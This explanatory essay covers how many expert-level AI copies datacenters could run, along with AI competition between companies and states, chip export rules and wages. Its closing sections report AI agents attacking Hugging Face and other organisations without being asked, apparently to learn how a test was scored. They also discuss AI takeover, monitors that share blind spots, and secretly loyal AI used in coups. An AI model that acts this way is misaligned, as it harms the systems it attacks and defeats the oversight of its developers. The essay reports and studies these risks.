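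Each copy gets less work done when it has to reason at length. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens per second, generating that many takes between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours. A copy that "thinks" six times as fast as a person might finish the task in about half the time or take more than five times as long. METR finds that agents usually finish its tasks several times faster than people, which suggests that they use closer to 100,000 tokens or generate more than 50 per second. The first AI to reach expert level could be slower if it has to reason at great length to perform that well.

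### How published estimates compare

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its models could already do. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI converted this into workers in two ways:

- A person thinks about 240,000 tokens' worth of words in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers.
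- GPT-5 needed 0.8 million to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR tasks, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would give only about 100,000. Nobody knows how many tokens are worth an hour of human work, so the range of estimates is very wide even with good data on chips.

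Milkweed estimated from prices, in *Compute as People*, that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, but only on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of about 8 million people at a time, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

The global stock of AI chips has since grown to the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). At 10% of capacity and 50 tokens per second per copy, that many H100s could run 150 million copies of the smaller model in the first table or 15 million of the larger one.

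In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) tested Amodei's phrase. A shortage of fast memory limits chip production, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. The full report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, concludes that these chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the best current models, or billions with efficient open models. Amodei's illustrative 50 million falls within the first range. But that range covers every company's chips worldwide, and today's best models don't yet match his "geniuses". Delays in building datacenters could also leave some chips unused for a while.

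AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that one leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027. Each would think at 500 words per second, which the forecast equates to 50 times human speed, and together they would use 6% of the company's computing power. The million chips in the first example could run about 760,000 copies of the smaller model at that speed, so the hardware estimate is plausible. It is less certain that a superintelligent model would need as little computing power per copy.

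### From copies to workers

To compare copies with employees, an analyst has to adjust for how long they work, how fast they are and how much of their work is useful:

**Full-time workers = copies × relative hours × relative speed × usable share × non-duplicated share**

An AI that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Of the other values below, the first two speeds come from GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks, and the rest are invented.

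| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Relative speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Usable share of the work | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Share that doesn't duplicate other work | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Full-time workers per copy | 0.05 | 1.9 | 34 |

A million copies could therefore do the work of about 50,000 or 34 million people. Any time people spend checking and correcting the results would reduce these totals.

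Companies run far fewer agents on their own research than these calculations allow. Anthropic's main internal research platform has roughly 30,000 agents working at a time. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. Epoch AI put the total staff of all the frontier AI companies in 2025 at around 10,000. Cotra thinks Anthropic's research labour would need to have grown four- to tenfold to explain its recent pace. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, it would have grown much more than that. An hour of an agent's time is probably worth much less, at least on average.

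OpenAI's figures also suggest sharply diminishing returns. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that the company got about three times as many hours of work by spending 40 times as much on computation.

A research company also has a reason to limit how many copies it runs, because they use chips it needs for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and an AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the company should run no copies. This conclusion is too strict for AI that saves researchers time on coding, but it helps explain why a company with enough chips for millions of copies might run only thousands.

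### Copies share their mistakes

A million human experts have different training and experience, so some of them will notice what others miss. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. If they all estimate the same quantity, averaging their answers removes only the errors they don't share. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth is:

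**Independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. If *ρ* is 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent experts, and adding another million hardly helps. If *ρ* is 0.01, they are worth about 100.

This matters most when copies forecast, choose a research direction or check one another's work. It matters less when they translate a million different documents, although the same mistake could then appear in all of them. If a program can check the answer, many copies can search for it in different ways. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks, so more copies would probably not have solved those.

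Amodei suggests training some groups of copies for particular kinds of work, which would make them less alike. A company could also give them different information, or use models from several developers.

### Returns to intelligence

Some projects could not be finished any sooner by a million independent experts than by a thousand. Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. The returns are high when a problem mainly needs better ideas and low when something else limits progress.

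| What limits progress | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes and experiments | An animal experiment can take months, and its result may determine the next one | Better methods that need fewer rounds |
| Missing data | Biologists rarely have data that isolate one effect from all the others | Better measuring tools |
| Human institutions | Regulation and public fear have held back nuclear power | Changing rules or persuading people |
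| Inherent complexity | Small errors ruin long-range predictions of how three bodies orbit one another | Very little |
| Laws of physics | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | Nothing |

Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of experiments. Making the thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total to just over six years. If better planning also reduces the experiments to two years, the project takes about two years, which is nearly five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the experiments would have to fit into less than a year. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from needing fewer experiments or running them at the same time.

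### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up biology about tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Examples include CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes, and cheap genome sequencing. Amodei gives three reasons to think that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often:

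- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.
- Many began as small projects that nobody expected much from, so money was not the main limit.

He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because some experiments have to come after others. Clinical trials are slow partly because they have to detect small benefits, so they would be less of an obstacle if AI found better drugs. For example, regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

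The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who make one great discovery usually get more money, equipment and students, so their later success doesn't come from skill alone. An overlooked idea is much easier to recognise after someone has shown that it works. Biologists have also heard for decades that computing would transform their field. Amodei replies that earlier tools only analysed data, whereas powerful AI would design experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out.

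Amodei's most ambitious prediction is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but much of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. No trial could show within ten years that people will live to 150, so researchers would need a reliable early measure of ageing, which he says may be the most important missing piece.

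Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, although it describes strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks. Amodei's tenfold estimate could also be too low, because it concerns AI somewhat better than the best human scientists, and a system that kept improving for 5 to 10 years might find shortcuts that those scientists would miss.

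### Who owns the datacenters?

Several companies already have enough hardware for a "country". Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle datacenter, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Under the first example's assumptions, this datacenter could run 7 million copies of the smaller model or 700,000 of the larger one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI datacenter in November 2026.

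Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the world's AI hardware, and developers such as Anthropic rent much of what they use. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share could grow a lot within a few years. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026.

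Chips are of little use for running AI workers without a good enough model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions needed to develop a cutting-edge model, and judged that three of them had achieved little with the money. The number of "countries" might therefore be closer to two than to five at first. That number would rise quickly if a developer released its model's weights, because anyone with enough chips could then run the model.

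Most of these "countries of geniuses" would be in the United States, where 72% of AI computing power has gone since 2022. About 10% has gone to China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei's datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as New Carlisle, Horinger could still run at least 490,000 copies of the smaller model or 49,000 of the larger one.

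## What would they mean for competition between companies and states?

The first developer of expert-level AI would have an advantage over everyone else, at least for a while. How long the advantage lasted would depend on how fast the developer improved its models and how easily others could copy them.

A lead measured in months understates the gap when AI is speeding up research:

**Gap in historical progress = lead in months × pace relative to the old pace**

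| Lead | At the old pace | At twice the old pace | At ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 120 months |

At the doubled pace METR reported for Anthropic, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the historical pace. At ten times the historical pace, it equals 40 months, roughly the time between GPT-4 and the models of July 2026. These figures assume that the leader has worked at the faster pace throughout its lead.

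If a competitor reaches the same methods four months after the leader, it speeds up too and stays four months behind. If it remains at the old pace while the leader moves ten times as fast, the gap grows each year by nine years' worth of progress at the old pace. But if the leader runs into diminishing returns, the competitor soon catches up.

Even with a large technical lead, a company or state needs time to turn it into factories or weapons, and may not use it to stop others from catching up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own, with help from spies.

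### What shrinks a lead?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months.

The average gap in scores was eight ECI points. The frontier usually gains 14 to 16 points a year, so that gap would be six or seven months of progress, and the lag depends partly on how one measures it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models poorly. None of these comparisons includes models that companies haven't released.

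Many of the best open models are Chinese, but estimates of the overall American lead vary. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months.

Competitors can close the gap in several ways:

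- **Distillation:** A developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Senior American officials call this "stealing" when Chinese companies do it to Claude or ChatGPT, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports. A leader can prevent most of it by not releasing its best model, but then it can't sell access to that model.
- **Theft:** Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a single hard drive. A thief could run them immediately, while a stolen recipe still requires the chips to train a model.
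- **Staff movement:** Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and California, where most leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Open-weight models may not keep up for long. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July that once China's models were dangerous, China would have much the same reasons as the United States to stop releasing them. It expected this to happen within about six months. Chinese companies could then stay just as close to the frontier while open-weight models fell further behind.

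### A coalition with the most chips

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI by protecting its supply chain, building quickly, and denying adversaries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that joined, making it steadily less attractive to stay out.

Anthropic has since argued that stopping distillation and chip-control evasion could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its estimate should be checked, though it may still be right.

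The coalition would start with most of the hardware, because nearly three-quarters of AI computing power is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share at less than 5% and Google's alone at about a quarter.

The Carnegie researchers modelled a 100-megawatt datacenter over 12 years to find out what decides where companies build. The table shows how much value an American site would lose from each change.

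| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is so expensive because a datacenter of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month, and its most expensive equipment costs about the same everywhere. Construction takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and permits. A long war in the Gulf could drop the Emirates from first to sixth among the ten countries studied.

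China isn't one of the ten, and its main shortage is chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced 1–4% as much AI chip capacity as the United States in 2025. It has ample land and generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024.

The Carnegie study argues that a clear democratic lead would make AI safer, because a close race pressures developers to cut corners. But trying to build that lead could make China race harder, which would restore the pressure. The argument is strongest if chip controls slow China more than they spur it on.

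### The November chip rule

Export controls limited which chips companies could ship to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips in other countries. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to stop this (BIS 2026).

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any datacenter that they know will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. At 10% of capacity, these chips could run about 7,600 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, at 50 tokens per second each.

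The limit covers a single datacenter or several that share work, so a company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power in unconnected datacenters. This would be more useful for running many agents than for training one large model.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-linked companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, and notes that the rule scraps a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

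China can still buy some American chips. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026) reports that Washington has allowed limited shipments of Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the Blackwell models that Chinese companies were renting abroad. Nvidia lobbied against the new rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to AI chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia*). If China's effective compute would otherwise grow 15-fold a year, losing that share would set it back by only about six weeks.

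The effect could be much larger for the best Chinese models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If they used those chips in rented datacenters, the rule affects the hardware they would need for their next models.

A shortage of chips would also limit how widely China could use its models. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* raises the possibility that the ratio of two countries' computing power matters more than the gap in capability between their models. If the models are equally good but one country has five times the chips, it can run five times as many AI workers.

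### A national project or a threat of sabotage?

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could protect superintelligence from a determined foreign intelligence service. He expected the American government to take charge of development by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. He thought a secure lead of a year or two would give the United States time to solve safety problems that it would have to rush through with a lead of only two months.

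The risk of theft is a reason for better security, but a government could require better security without running the project. China would also see a national project as a sign that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, and the project would give one government unusual power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals would not let such a project finish. A state that feared another's superintelligence could spy on the work, then covertly damage the training run, and finally attack the datacenters or their power supply. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building datacenters away from cities.

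Critics, including Wildeford, doubt that the threat would work:

- A rival may not see the crucial advance, especially if it comes from better algorithms rather than a huge new datacenter.
- AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack.
- Sabotage might only cause a delay, because the developer could keep copies of the weights elsewhere.
- Bombing a datacenter in a country with nuclear weapons could start a much worse war.

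Hendrycks has replied that a threat can deter without perfect information or a precise threshold. Nuclear deterrence also relies on some uncertainty about what would provoke an attack. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which can wait until after an attack, sabotage must happen before the rival succeeds. That makes mistakes more likely, particularly when the evidence is as unclear as it is about how much AI contributes to Anthropic's progress.

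### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI as a race could encourage countries to neglect safety, even if no race was under way. A simple game shows how this could happen. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Other country is careful | Other country races |
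|---|---|---|
| This country is careful | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the other country races is *q*, being careful is worth 4(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Being careful is better only when *q* is below one-third. Politicians who convince their country that its rival is racing can therefore make racing the sensible choice, and the rival can reason the same way.

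The result changes if a country that races alone gains a permanent advantage. If that advantage raises its payoff from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever the other country does. Much of the argument about talk of an AI race therefore depends on whether the first developer would keep its lead.

American officials often use this language. After the November chip rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called China "our foremost enemy" and spoke of protecting America's lead "in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

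Chinese policy is harder to interpret. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI, and aims for more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That looks more like a plan for industry than an attempt to reach superintelligence first. But the Carnegie study reports that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014 and added a fund of up to $47.5 billion in 2024. Each country could therefore find evidence for the claim that the other is racing.

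Chinese scholars quoted in state media call for practical cooperation. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations on* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says officials should now put the two presidents' understandings into practice, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says the United States must deal with the problems its chip rule has created. State media are unlikely to print sharp criticism of Beijing, so these comments are a better guide to the official line than to the range of Chinese opinion.

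### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up what Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

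Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control.

Neither promise limits how capable an AI either country may build. An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would make sabotage less likely, but it would not reduce the reward for being first.

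The chip dispute could still undo this progress. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough and that China had threatened countermeasures against the new controls. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### Could one company dominate?

The loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips could also help the leading company extend its lead. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2024 that the market tends towards a few large companies, because developing a frontier model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs comparatively little.

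The faster effective compute grows, the smaller the lead a company gets from outspending a rival. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If they started level and kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would be spending 2.4 times as much after three years. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that advantage equals just under four months of progress. If that growth slowed to twofold a year, it would equal about 15 months.

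Open models also limit what the leading company can charge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. A company with the best model can charge a high price only for work that cheaper models can't do yet.

A leader could avoid this competition by using its best AI to develop drugs, trade shares or write software for its own profit instead of selling access to it. This strategy would be most attractive if the lead was large, and it would also prevent competitors from distilling the model. But the leader would still need capital, factories and government permission to dominate many industries, and getting these would give competitors time to catch up.

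### Wages when labour can be copied

If AI can do a job as well as a person, an employer won't pay the person much more than the AI costs:

**Highest wage = hourly rent of a chip ÷ number of workers the chip can replace**

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and replaces two workers. Employers would then pay each worker at most $1.50 an hour. But if each worker's labor is worth $50 an hour and chips are scarce, employers would bid the rent up towards $100, and wages could stay near $50. Chip owners would receive most of the income from AI until manufacturers made enough chips to bring the rent down.

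Before AI can do everything, automation can raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. For example, AI might do part of the work at no cost while displaced workers move to the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5 and people still do a share *h* of the work, output per person and the average wage both rise by a factor of 1 ÷ *h*².

| Share of work AI can do | Average wage |
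|---|---|
| None | 1× |
| 30% | 2× |
| 50% | 4× |
| 90% | 100× |
| All | Falls to the cost of running a copy |

The numbers are far too generous, because AI isn't free and not everyone can change jobs. But they show why a long rise in wages would not prove that workers are safe. Korinek and Donghyun Suh found a similar pattern in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where wages can rise for years and then collapse as AI takes over the last tasks. Wages can fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds the equipment those workers need in other jobs.

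Growth depends on the same bottlenecks. In the example, automating 30% of the work doubles output once, which adds about 7% a year if the doubling takes a decade. Growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over more of the work. If AI can do all of it, including building chips and datacenters, more output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output. In Pascual Restrepo's model in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economy grows with computing power in the long run, while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

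Governments get much of their revenue from taxing wages. If wage income moved to AI companies, countries that hosted none of them could lose revenue without gaining a new source. This gives them a reason to want datacenters within their borders, although a foreign company might still control the models running there.

### How the date changes the answers

A datacenter approved in December 2026 would open around the end of 2028 in the United States and in mid-2030 in Germany. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, most of the computing power would be in countries that already have it or are well into building it. By 2045, almost any country with enough money and electricity could have built its own datacenters.

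| | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely leaders | One or two American companies | Hard to predict, with China much better placed |
| Chip controls | China has little time to replace American chips | China has had nearly 20 more years to build its own industry |
| Copying | Security at a few companies matters most | More countries can reach the frontier without stealing |
| Deterrence | Few large targets, but no agreed threshold for an attack | Time to agree on limits, but more datacenters to watch |
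| Market power | Scarce chips favour companies that already have them | Cheaper chips help newcomers, but slower growth makes a spending advantage last longer |
| Wages | Chip rents may protect wages briefly, but workers have little time to adjust | Cheap chips lower the ceiling on wages, but governments have had time to change taxes and benefits |

If transformative AI arrived in 2027, China would still lack chips, so the advantage in electricity it has built since 2000 would help it little. That advantage could be decisive in 2045 if China had learned to make chips by then. Chip controls therefore make more sense if transformative AI is expected soon than if it is expected in 2045, when there is more reason to worry that the controls will have pushed China to build an industry that no longer needs American technology.

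Competition wouldn't necessarily be more even if transformative AI arrived later. If AI research sped up tenfold in 2045, a lead of a few months would still equal years of progress at the earlier pace, and a different country might hold that lead.

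## Who would control them?

Whoever owns the datacenters might not control expert-level AI, because the AI might act in ways its developers never intended. The companies and governments competing to build it usually assume that the owners will decide what it does. If so, a few people could gain more power than any ruler has had. Since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have said that development should slow down so that safety work can catch up.

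### Would the AI do what its developers intend?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what his "country of geniuses" could do if it had motives of its own. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, he thinks it would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The AIs would have no bodies, but they could take over robots and connected infrastructure, or get people to act for them.

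Amodei is less certain that it would try. He rejects the view that AI can only do what people train it to do, and also the opposite view that training an AI to achieve goals will inevitably make it seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks the second view wrongly assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal, when real models pick up a wide range of humanlike traits from their training text. A model might still imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral principle to a murderous extreme. He concludes that such behaviour is possible but not inevitable.

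Yudkowsky and other critics reply that power would be just as useful to an AI with a hundred goals as to an AI with one. They also expect the humanlike quirks to matter less as AI gets better at achieving its goals. Evidence from today's models can't settle this, because the critics' argument is about much more capable systems.

A country of humans contains people who disagree, leak secrets and refuse orders, but a flaw in one copy of a model is probably a flaw in all of them. This also makes the copies poor at monitoring each other. If three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. Copies with the same blind spots could all miss the same 10%.

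Using models from several companies would help, but perhaps not much. Amodei points out that AI companies use similar training methods, which might fail in similar ways, so he doubts that rival AIs would keep one another in check as reliably as rival countries do.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the incident as part of a joint project between the two companies.

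Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident at the company. The Associated Press reported later that month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal judgement, and he doesn't derive the dates from a model.

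The incidents show that large numbers of agents can work together on something their developers did not want. They are weaker evidence that AI will seek power for its own sake, because the agents in the OpenAI case seem to have been trying to do well on a test. But an AI could still do great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal.

Optimists reply that developers can find and correct such faults. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* quotes Amodei's view that a combination of methods can deal with the risk. Developers can train models to hold good values, study their inner workings, and publish any worrying behaviour they find, while governments set rules for the whole industry. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" of values and principles. In January, Amodei said the company aimed to train Claude by the end of 2026 so that it almost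 never goes against the constitution's spirit.

The 2026 incidents support this reply in one respect, since the companies investigated them and published what they found. But according to its technical report, OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. A faster or better hidden attack could have done its damage by then.

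Faults that don't show up in tests are harder to correct. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that developers struggle to rule out deception or power-seeking because they can't see how models work inside. This also makes it hard to prove that the danger exists. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) notes that Amodei still thinks researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside their models.

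Developers could also run out of time to find faults in their AI systems. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning to make it reliably follow the companies' intentions. If such a system had hidden faults and then designed its successors, developers would have to find those faults while AI was changing faster than ever.

Nobody can say precisely how likely a catastrophe is. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, objects that no empirical method can produce such a number for an intelligence that doesn't exist yet. Hubinger's figure is an informed opinion, as is Christiano's estimate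 of the risk of an AI takeover.

### Which people would command them?

Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress or kill others. This danger would grow if developers succeeded in making AI obedient. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

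*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. In an invented example, each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Three things would make a coup easier:

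- **Open loyalty to one person:** A leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI systems that answer only to that leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** Someone who helps to build an AI makes it serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that AI then helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

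A single company could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, since developers use their best models before releasing them. Anthropic's main research platform already runs about 30,000 agents at a time. If they were all as good as the best human experts, anyone who could direct them without supervision would have a larger expert staff than most governments.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government. A private group could build its own AI-controlled forces. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts, elections and other checks on their power. The third route requires no robot army, and each step might look legal at the time.

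To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers so that one secret loyalty can't compromise every system.

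One objection is that a coup of this kind requires AI that reliably obeys the coup's leader. If developers can't yet ensure that obedience, the leader might be handing power to the AI. That risk gives a careful plotter reason to hesitate, but it doesn't protect anyone from a reckless one. A coup could also make an AI takeover easier, because the leader would already have removed the people who could have stopped the AI.

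Other people would also have AI, and if several companies have models of similar quality, a government could use some of them to detect or resist a plot. That protection is weakest when one developer has a long lead. Building an army of robots would take years and be hard to hide, so the private army seems the least likely route in the near future.

The safeguards can conflict with each other and with other goals. Sharing the best models with more groups makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also makes the models easier to steal or misuse. An AI that refuses to help with a coup must judge which orders are legitimate. If it judges badly, it might obey a plotter or refuse a lawful government.

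Axios reported that in January Amodei named AI companies themselves as a possible source of concentrated power. In November, Axios described a debate inside Anthropic about whether people should ever deliberately hand power to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

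People could still lose control without voting to give it up. The Indian Express article warns that a "human in the loop" may be legally responsible for a decision without having enough time or understanding to change it. If an official has one minute to check each AI decision and a proper check takes an hour, the official has little control over the decisions they approve.

### Can anyone choose the pace?

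An open letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He wants companies to take enough time to make each new model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He does not want to stop training new models. He said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what could go wrong.

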